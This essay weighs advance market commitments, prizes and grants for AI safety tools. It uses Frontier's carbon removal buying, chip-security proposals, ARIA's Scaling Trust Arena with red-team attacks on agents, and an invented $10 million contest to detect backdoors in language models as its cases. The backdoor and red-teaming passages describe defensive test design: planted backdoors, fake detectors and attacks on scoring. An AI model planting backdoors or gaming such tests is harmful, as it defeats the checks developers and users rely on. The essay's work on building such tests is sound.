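Frontier, which the payments company Stripe launched with other firms in 2022, has made similar promises for a less mature technology. It first committed to spend about $1 billion by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air. In June 2026 its members, including Google and Anthropic, added $915 million, for a total of $1.8 billion (Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026)).

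By October 2026 Frontier's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of the contracted amount. This is not necessarily a failure, since many contracts run for years and more than two-thirds of the delivered tons came after November 2025. But Frontier expects some deliveries to come late or not at all.

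Frontier also pays some young companies early through small "prepurchases" and signs larger "offtake" contracts to buy what they later deliver. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns biological waste into oil and stores it underground, received a prepurchase in 2024. After NULIFE had delivered more than half of that order, Frontier arranged a $44.2 million contract for 122,000 tons by 2030 (Frontier, 2025). Most of the money goes into offtake contracts, which made up $254 million of the $264 million that Frontier's *Annual update 2025* reported for that year. Frontier still plans to offer research grants.

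Frontier examined more than 500 companies and chose which ones to buy from, rather than making an open offer to anyone who met a specification, so it needed expert staff much as a grant funder does. The buyers also can't judge the product by using it, because a company that pays for a ton of carbon removal notices no difference if the ton stays in the air. Frontier has to rely on measurement, and when it began there were no independent registries or agreed methods for permanent carbon removal. Buyers of many safety tools would also struggle to judge them through use, since an AI company can use a poor detector for years without noticing what it misses.

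### Proposals for AI safety

By October 2026 no funder seems to have signed an AMC for an AI safety product. The British government has made one for AI chips, but its aim is faster hardware. UK Government (2025) offered to spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* raised the commitment to £150 million in June 2026. A separate £120 million programme helps companies design and test new chips, so the government is paying for some of the development as well as promising to be a customer.

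Delaney suggests an advance market commitment (AMC), in which a funder would promise to buy a set number of devices that would let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones.

A data-centre company has little reason to buy one voluntarily, because the device makes its chips less useful. If the restriction costs the company more than $4,000, a subsidy for the manufacturer won't help, and the company might refuse even a free device. Sales would depend on a law or an international agreement, and the developer can do little to bring about either. The foundation could guarantee to buy 1,000 devices itself and store them until governments needed them. A stockpile might be worthwhile, because negotiators could then agree on something that already existed, but the foundation would lose the buyer's "kill switch" and would have to test the devices thoroughly.

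Another 2026 proposal, posted on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, covers tools for studying models' internal workings, systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters. If a tool met a specification, donors would top up its price for qualifying AI companies until their use reached a set dollar amount. The proposal gives neither the amount nor a specification, and writing a specification could be expensive. An advocate of large safety prizes puts the cost of designing the vaccine AMC at $1 million to $2 million, based on an AI model's estimate. That would be about 0.1% of the AMC's $1.5 billion, but 4 to 7% of a $28 million pledge.

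The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants hardware on AI chips that could prove what a chip has been used for, or stop it from working without a valid licence. To get companies to develop this hardware, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes "advance export market commitments". Under these, the US Commerce Department would promise chip companies easier access to foreign customers if they built in a stated set of security features. For example, the department could agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or to approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China.

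CNAS borrows the idea of a promised market but offers permission to sell rather than a subsidy. This could motivate a large chip company far more than our foundation's $28 million, at no direct cost to taxpayers. However, the government would give up some control over exports, and companies may doubt that a later administration would keep the promise. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes a similar proposal but would exclude China and Russia, because people there might find ways around the security features.

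Customers may also dislike these features. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing claims that someone could track the chip or disable it remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that American chips with built-in enforcement could leave room for foreign competitors. An ordinary AMC pays only for what buyers want, so one for such chips might fail even if the hardware worked.

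### When the buyers are also the ones being checked

Unlike the governments that bought pneumococcal vaccine, an AI company choosing an audit tool might have a reason to prefer a weak one. Suppose a specification requires a tool to find 60% of known flaws, and two tools qualify, one finding 60% and the other 95%. If the company has to publish what the tool finds, it may well buy the weaker one, and the foundation would pay the same subsidy for either. The foundation could pay a larger subsidy for a higher score on hidden tests, or it could let someone else choose the tool, such as a regulator, an insurer or a bank that is about to use the company's model.

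There are also very few frontier AI companies. If five companies each plan to buy 800 of our verification devices and one changes its mind, sales fall to 3,200 and the developer loses $2.4 million on average. With so few customers, each one can also bargain hard, so the foundation should set the buyer's price in the contract along with the subsidy. Even then, it may pay for something the companies would have bought anyway. They already have good reason to protect their models from theft, for instance, so a subsidy for security tools might mostly save them money.

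Specifications can also become outdated. The Serum Institute's vaccine could still qualify in 2019, a decade after the AMC began, but a tool for auditing the language models of 2026 may be useless on the models companies are training in 2029. The foundation could fix the pass mark but have its committee choose new test models every year. The developer would then know how well its tool had to perform, though not on which models, and would need a larger subsidy to cover the cost of keeping the tool up to date. Ending the offer after two or three years would also help. That deadline suits software better than new chips, because CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

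Much basic research produces nothing to count or sell. If a researcher publishes a paper explaining why some models learn to deceive their users, everyone can read it and no company has to buy it. Publishing that paper may be the most useful thing the researcher can do, but an advance market commitment (AMC) would pay nothing for it. Grants and prizes remain the only practical ways to fund such work.

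An AMC best suits safety products that can be counted and tested, and whose buyer is worse off if they don't work. A hospital that wants to check another company's model for backdoors before using it would be a better customer than the company that trained the model. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes similar demand for verification hardware from customers who want to know that they are getting the model they paid for, and from data-centre companies that want to prove they keep their clients' work confidential. The same devices could later help to verify an international agreement. Governments could also be early buyers, since they could install the devices in their own supercomputers without waiting for a treaty.

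### Grants before the first sale

Verification hardware is still at an early stage. In August 2026, tomsmilton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that funders had spent less than £15 million on technical work aimed at international agreements, and that about 15 engineers were working on it full-time. The writer runs a company that develops verification technology and openly says the article serves the company's interests, but the field is clearly small. The writer asks the British government for early grants, a research team and joint experiments, rather than a promise to buy. Other funders have also supported this kind of work upfront, for example through the *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*.

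A grant can precede an AMC. Suppose $3 million of the $12 million for our device goes to a prototype that shows whether the idea works, and the other $9 million goes to engineering. A developer whose prototype fails can stop and save the $9 million.

| Plan | Grant | Subsidy per device | Pledge for 4,000 devices | Foundation's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, all $12 million spent before anyone knows | None | $7,000 | $28 million | $14 million |
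| AMC, developer stops if the prototype fails | None | $4,750 | $19 million | $9.5 million |
| Grant for the prototype, then the AMC | $3 million | $3,250 | $13 million | $9.5 million |

Stopping early saves $4.5 million on average, whoever pays for the prototype. The grant does not add to that saving in this example, but it lets a team without $3 million take part and reduces the amount the foundation has to keep in reserve. As with any milestone grant, the foundation would need to choose the team and check the prototype carefully.

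The foundation then has to decide when to sign the AMC. At the start, neither side knows what each device will cost to make. After building the prototype, the developer will have a better idea than the foundation, and may overstate the subsidy it needs. Kremer and colleagues show that because of this, a product that still needs research can sometimes be cheaper for a donor to support than one that is nearly ready. But it is harder to write a specification for something nobody has built. The foundation could agree the subsidy and the maximum number of devices at the start, and let the committee settle the detailed tests once it has seen a working prototype, before the developer spends the $9 million.

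## Assembling a whole programme

A funder who wants to run a test, a contest and follow-on grants has to plan all three together, because the grants depend on the contest to identify teams, and the contest depends on a test that somebody has to pay for before any team can enter. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is trying this in Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million for secure coordination between AI agents.

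### ARIA's three tracks

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, and more and more of these tasks involve dealing with other people's agents. ARIA wants tools that let agents negotiate with unfamiliar agents without leaking their users' private information. One challenge under consideration in ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) gives each agent some private data. The agents earn points for finding the items they have in common and lose points if any of them learns anything else about the others' data.

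ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a set of answers to applicants, says "this is not an AI safety programme" and warns that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. The programme is still relevant because ARIA also has to test whether a tool holds up against people trying to defeat it.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives the size of the grants and the prize pool, and the request for an Arena builder adds the cost of running the contest:

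| Track | What ARIA pays for | Who receives the money | Planned sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | A contest that anyone in the world can enter | A builder and operator, and the prizewinners | About £10 million over three years to build and run it, and £8 million in initial prizes |
| Tooling | Open-source agents, and components that any agent can use | Four to six teams, for three months to a year | £200,000 to £2 million each |
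| Fundamental Research | Theory, and new ways to secure agents in the digital and physical world | Three research centres and four to 12 smaller teams, for six to 18 months | £2 million to £3 million per centre, £100,000 to £300,000 per smaller team |

By these figures, the first round of grants would cost between £7 million and £25 million. The prize pool is about 16% of the programme's £49.8 million, and ARIA expects to spend more on running the contest than on the initial prizes. A funder who sets the prize money first and treats the test as overhead will probably budget too little for the test.

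ARIA's *Scaling Trust* lists 14 short projects that ARIA funded between December 2025 and February 2026, before the main grants. Some explored how to design the Arena. Funding these projects was a cheap way to look for problems before committing millions.

### Scores and prizes in the Arena

In an Arena challenge, several agents each receive a task and a set of security rules, such as never revealing certain data. They interact and then report what they did. ARIA plans to score each agent separately for usefulness and security, because an agent could avoid leaking data by never communicating, but it would then be useless. ARIA may also measure cost and how well an agent does across different challenges.

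Amazon dealt with the same problem by multiplying the two measures into a single score. ARIA wants to plot them separately, which gives more information, but it will still need a rule for choosing between a very useful agent that occasionally leaks and a less useful one that never does.

Some entrants will be red teams, which try only to make other agents break their security rules. ARIA also plans to enter its own basic agent and basic red team. If it keeps these unchanged from season to season, they can serve as the fixed opponents that Amazon's contest lacked.

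ARIA has set aside £250,000 a quarter to share among the active challenges "until we get to a good metric", and £1 million for each season's grand prize. Small rewards are sensible while the test is new, because they limit how much money a faulty test can misdirect. ARIA planned to run four quarterly seasons after a trial one. If both kinds of prize continued at that pace, the £8 million would last about six quarters.

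To help smaller teams, ARIA intends to provide computing credits, hardware kits and grants, according to its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026). Newcomers can also start from the open-source agents that the Tooling teams build. But ARIA told prospective builders that the Arena would not guarantee fairness between teams with different hardware or computing budgets. A rich team could still win by running a larger model, unless a challenge limits computing or rewards cheap solutions.

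Competitors can keep their agents secret during a season but must make a winning agent open-source to claim the prize. ARIA expects to release work by default after 60 days, with delays for dangerous vulnerabilities. The open-source requirement could backfire for the small quarterly rewards. A team that wins £50,000 in one challenge may prefer not to claim the money, because it might have to give its rivals an agent that could have won £1 million the next season. However, an agent that is secure only while its code is secret is not very secure, and the Arena ought to expose that weakness.

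### How the tracks are meant to help each other

Suppose a researcher proves that no agent can negotiate in unrestricted English without some risk of being tricked into revealing data. Tooling teams can then stop trying to build such an agent and develop a restricted language for negotiation instead. Arena competitors build agents that use the language, and red teams attack them. If an attack works, the tooling teams fix the language, and if the attack is a new kind, researchers have a new question to study. ARIA hopes for this sort of exchange, with ideas starting in any of the three tracks.

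It also plans to fund contact between them. At regular "build weeks", researchers will explain their work to the engineers, who will help competitors use their tools. Competitors who find a vulnerability in a funded tool will receive a reward. Winning agents will go into a public library for other teams to build on.

The Arena results should then influence later grants. ARIA will judge Tooling teams partly by their Arena rank, their improvement from quarter to quarter, and whether agents score better after adopting their components. It plans a second call for proposals in mid-2027, along with a review of which tools deserve more money. It would choose agents to develop for real use from both the best performers and those that might do well with more funding. This makes the Arena a contest for follow-on grants, and it helps that a poor score doesn't rule a team out.

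For fundamental research, ARIA will instead agree milestones with each team and discuss them every quarter, because it wants to hire excellent people and avoid short-term metrics. It describes these discussions as supportive and expects the milestones to change. A theorist whose work will matter in ten years should not have to win a contest next spring, but this means ARIA will learn little from the Arena about which theorists to keep funding.

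### A late Arena

ARIA's first call closed on 24 March 2026, with contracts due by 12 June, and ARIA has since funded a first group of projects. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now invites further applications for Tooling and Fundamental Research on a rolling basis, though ARIA expects to fund only a few and may fund none in some quarters. The next cut-off is 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

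The Arena is behind schedule. ARIA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, and the builders were due to release a first public version between July and September, with a full launch in October. ARIA is now building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects it to go live in early 2027. An initial specification is out for comment.

The design has also become more ambitious, which may explain some of the delay. ARIA originally suggested starting with a digital Arena and adding robots and sensors later. The Arena in ARIA's *Scaling Trust* is a physical site in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products.

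The delay matters because the grants started before the Arena was ready. A three-month Tooling project that began in June 2026 would have ended in September, long before its tool could be tested against an opponent in the Arena. Even a one-year project would have only a few months of Arena results. ARIA had hoped to have run a trial season and improved the challenges by the mid-2027 review, but it may have only one or two quarters of scores from a new test.

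The Arena has awarded no prizes, so nobody can yet judge the programme's main ideas. There is no evidence on whether the Arena's scores identify agents that are secure in real use, whether funded tools raise those scores, or whether good teams will accept the open-source terms. The delay is evidence that a live test can take longer to build than a funder expects.

### Paying for tools and scoring them

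ARIA argues that it can offer "neutral testing grounds" that no AI company could. This is partly right, because ARIA has no model to sell, whereas Amazon scored attacks on its own model. But ARIA pays for some of the tools that will compete, and improved scores would make its programme look successful. It also chooses the challenges and can add or retire some each quarter.

ARIA could favour the tools it funds without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a funded tool beats its rivals in five of ten challenges, and ARIA then retires three that the tool lost because they now seem unrealistic. The tool's win rate rises from 50% to 71%, or five of seven, even though the tool hasn't improved. Funded teams may also learn more than outsiders about coming challenges because they talk to ARIA's staff every quarter.

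In its February 2026 thesis, ARIA proposed a Challenge Oversight Board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to "adjudicate rule changes". Six weeks later, the request for an Arena builder described a Safety Oversight Committee that could give "independent opinions" on matters including rule changes, while ARIA would still choose the challenges. The two bodies may be separate, but if the committee has replaced the board, ARIA can overrule the people overseeing it.

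To address this conflict, a board with real power could approve changes before anyone sees the scores they would affect, and keep a retired challenge running for one more quarter so that everyone can compare results with and without it. It could also commission a few challenges from people ARIA does not fund and keep those challenges secret until competitors have submitted their agents. If funded tools came first on ARIA's challenges but did no better than average on the outsiders' challenges, the board would have good evidence of bias. For this to work, most of the board's members should have no ARIA grants.

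A committee that can only give opinions should at least publish them, along with ARIA's replies. ARIA intends to release the Arena's transcripts at some point, under a licence that lets anyone use them. Releasing them may be the best protection, because outsiders could rescore the conversations by their own rules.

The contract with the builders could create another conflict of interest. ARIA said it might consider payments linked to use of the Arena. A builder paid this way would gain from making the Arena popular, and popularity is easier to measure than the accuracy of its scores. ARIA could reduce the problem by paying part of any bonus only if an outside team reproduces a sample of the scores.

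### A $10 million programme for backdoor detection

Suppose our foundation has $10 million, twice its earlier budget, and wants backdoor detectors that AI developers can rely on. The sums and dates below are invented to show how the parts of the programme fit together.

| Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|
| Build the test and attack it | $1 million |
| Stipends for ten entrants, at $250,000 each | $2.5 million |
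| Prizes | $1.5 million |
| Five follow-on grants, at $700,000 each | $3.5 million |
| Held back for detectors that survive a year of open attack | $1 million |
| Administration | $0.5 million |

The foundation pays $6 million, or 60%, for work and $2.5 million, or 25%, for results. The rest goes on the test and administration.

From January to June 2027, two teams that do not share their methods train the hidden models for the test. Thirty large models cost $400,000, at the earlier estimate of about $13,300 each, and 100 small models cost $150,000, at $1,500 each. Half the models of each size are clean, but they go through similar training so that a detector can't pass just by noticing that someone has modified a model. The two teams' salaries cost $250,000.

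The last $200,000 pays a third group to cheat. They build fake detectors, such as one that flags every model or one that recognises a single training recipe, and try to steal the answers from the scoring computer. The foundation runs existing detection methods on the same models and uses the results to set a minimum score for the prizes.

The foundation publishes the rules and takes proposals in July and August 2027. It funds ten teams and lets others enter without funding. Each funded team receives $100,000 on 1 September and another $150,000 at the end of December if it has a detector that does better than guessing on a few small models.

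**The contest runs from January to June 2028.** Entries close on 31 May. Each team also submits a two-page plan for further work, which the foundation reads in June while an outside tester runs the detectors. Results on the small models mostly determine the ranking, and results on the large ones show whether it holds for models closer to those that companies sell. The best three detectors above the minimum score win $600,000, $400,000 and $300,000, and the best one from a team without a stipend wins $200,000.

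From July 2028 to June 2029, the foundation funds further work and opens the best detectors to attack. Five teams receive $300,000 each in July and can receive another $400,000 each in January. Because contest scores depend partly on luck, the foundation considers the plans and the tester's notes as well as the ranking. Meanwhile, anyone may attack the submitted versions of the five best detectors that reached the minimum. Each detector has $200,000 at stake. It fails if an attacker produces 20 models that have working backdoors but are otherwise normal, and the detector misses more than half of them. The tester must reproduce the attack. The first successful attacker receives $50,000 of that detector's $200,000, and the foundation keeps the rest.

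The $1.5 million for the test and administration is probably the weakest part of this budget. Rethink Priorities assumed $10 million in operating costs even for its cheapest contest, and ARIA expects to pay about £10 million for the Arena. If the test costs $2 million, the foundation should give fewer follow-on grants rather than skip the attacks on the test, because a bad test would lead the foundation to fund the wrong teams.

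### Where the foundation can stop

The foundation reviews the programme every six months. The table assumes that it spends the administration money evenly, at $50,000 a quarter.

| Date | Spent so far | Question to decide | Saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | $1.1 million | Do all the fake detectors fail the test? | $8.9 million |
| 31 December 2027 | $2.2 million | Do at least three teams have a detector that does better than guessing? | $7.8 million |
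| 30 June 2028 | $3.8 million | Has any detector reached the minimum score? | $6.2 million if none has |
| 31 December 2028 | $6.9 million | Is the follow-on work producing something that outsiders can use? | $2 million |
| 30 June 2029 | $9 million | Which detectors have survived the attacks? | Up to $1 million, less payments to attackers |

The foundation can save much less once somebody wins. If detectors reach the minimum in June 2028, it owes the prizes and has to run the year of attacks it promised, so it can save only the $3.5 million for follow-on grants. The foundation should state the grounds for cancelling the contest in the rules before anyone enters, to avoid a dispute like the one over XPRIZE's food prize.

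Suppose the foundation has a 20% chance of stopping at the first decision. If it continues, it has a 10% chance of stopping at the second, and then a 30% chance of finding no adequate detector at the third. The programme therefore has about an even chance of producing a detector that passes. If the foundation spends the full $10 million whenever a detector passes, the average cost is about $6.3 million. The cost per successful programme is about $12.4 million, compared with $19.8 million if the foundation always spent the full $10 million, though it still needs to hold that amount in reserve.

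The foundation could fund the entrants in April 2027, five months sooner, instead of waiting for the third group to finish attacking the test. If the test then turned out to be hopeless, the foundation would have wasted $1 million in first instalments, which at a 20% risk is an average loss of $200,000. Suppose a detector worth $4 million loses $2 million of its value over a year, as in an earlier example. Saving five months is then worth about $830,000 if the programme succeeds, or a little over $400,000 on average. An impatient funder should therefore start early, provided that teams can do useful work before they know the exact test. By the same reasoning, ARIA was not necessarily wrong to award grants before the Arena was ready, but the gap is now longer than some of its grants can cover.

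### Warning signs

| Step | Warning sign | What the foundation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test | A fake detector passes by recognising one team's training recipe | Pay another team to plant backdoors in a new way, or stop |
| Building the test | An existing method finds nearly every backdoor | Make the task harder, or cancel the contest and pay to improve that method |
| Choosing entrants | Few good teams apply | Ask the teams that stayed away which terms put them off |
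| Midpoint check | Detectors do well on one team's models and badly on the other's | Tell the entrants about the gap while they can still fix it |
| Final scoring | The large models produce a very different ranking from the small ones | Give the plans and the tester's notes more weight in choosing follow-on grants |
| Follow-on work | After six months, nobody outside the team has run the detector | Delay the second instalment until somebody has |
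| Open attack | Hardly anyone attacks | Raise the reward for attackers, up to the $200,000 at stake |

A year with few attacks can easily be mistaken for evidence that the detectors are robust, so the foundation should require a minimum number of serious attempts to break each detector before the year starts to count. It can offer a larger reward for breaking detectors that nobody has tried to break, since the reward is paid from the holdback.

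The foundation should also review requests to change the rules carefully at every step. It has the same conflict of interest as ARIA, because it will want the ten teams it picked to do well. The staff member who chooses the teams should not be able to change the test, and the people who train the hidden models should not see the proposals. A panel of three outsiders could approve rule changes for a few thousand dollars a year.

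### Records for a comparison with plain grants

A successful programme would not show that plain grants would have done worse. The foundation could have split the $10 million among 14 teams, giving each about $700,000. To allow a comparison, it should ask its reviewers in August 2027 to rank all the proposals as if they were awarding ordinary grants, then put the list away until the contest is over.

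In July 2028 the foundation can compare the list with the results. Suppose the five highest-scoring detectors all come from the ten funded teams. If the reviewers had ranked those ten teams no better than chance, their top five would include two or three of the contest's top five on average. If all five matched, that would suggest the reviewers could have picked the same teams without a contest. Four matches would be weaker evidence, because that would happen by luck about one time in ten. ARIA could make the same check by comparing its reviewers' opinions of the 2026 proposals with the tools' later performance in the Arena.

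The foundation should also keep:

- every proposal, including the rejected ones, with the reviewers' scores
- each detector's result on each hidden model, with the two teams' models kept separate
- the reasons for each decision to continue or stop, written before anyone knows the outcome
- the hours that staff, reviewers and judges spend
- what entrants spend of their own money, including the unpaid teams that drop out
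- every attempted attack on a detector, including the failures
- who is using each detector one and two years after the programme ends.

These records let the foundation calculate the full cost of a detector that works. If three of the five survive the attacks, the foundation spends $9.7 million, or about $3.2 million for each survivor. A plain grant programme will look cheaper because it doesn't pay for a test, but it won't show how many of its detectors work. The foundation can offer free tests on the same hidden models for any detector built with a plain grant from another funder. Each extra test costs little, and a few dozen would give a rough success rate for plain grants.

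Rejected applicants are worth contacting too. If half of them built their detectors anyway, much of the work the foundation funded might have happened without its money.
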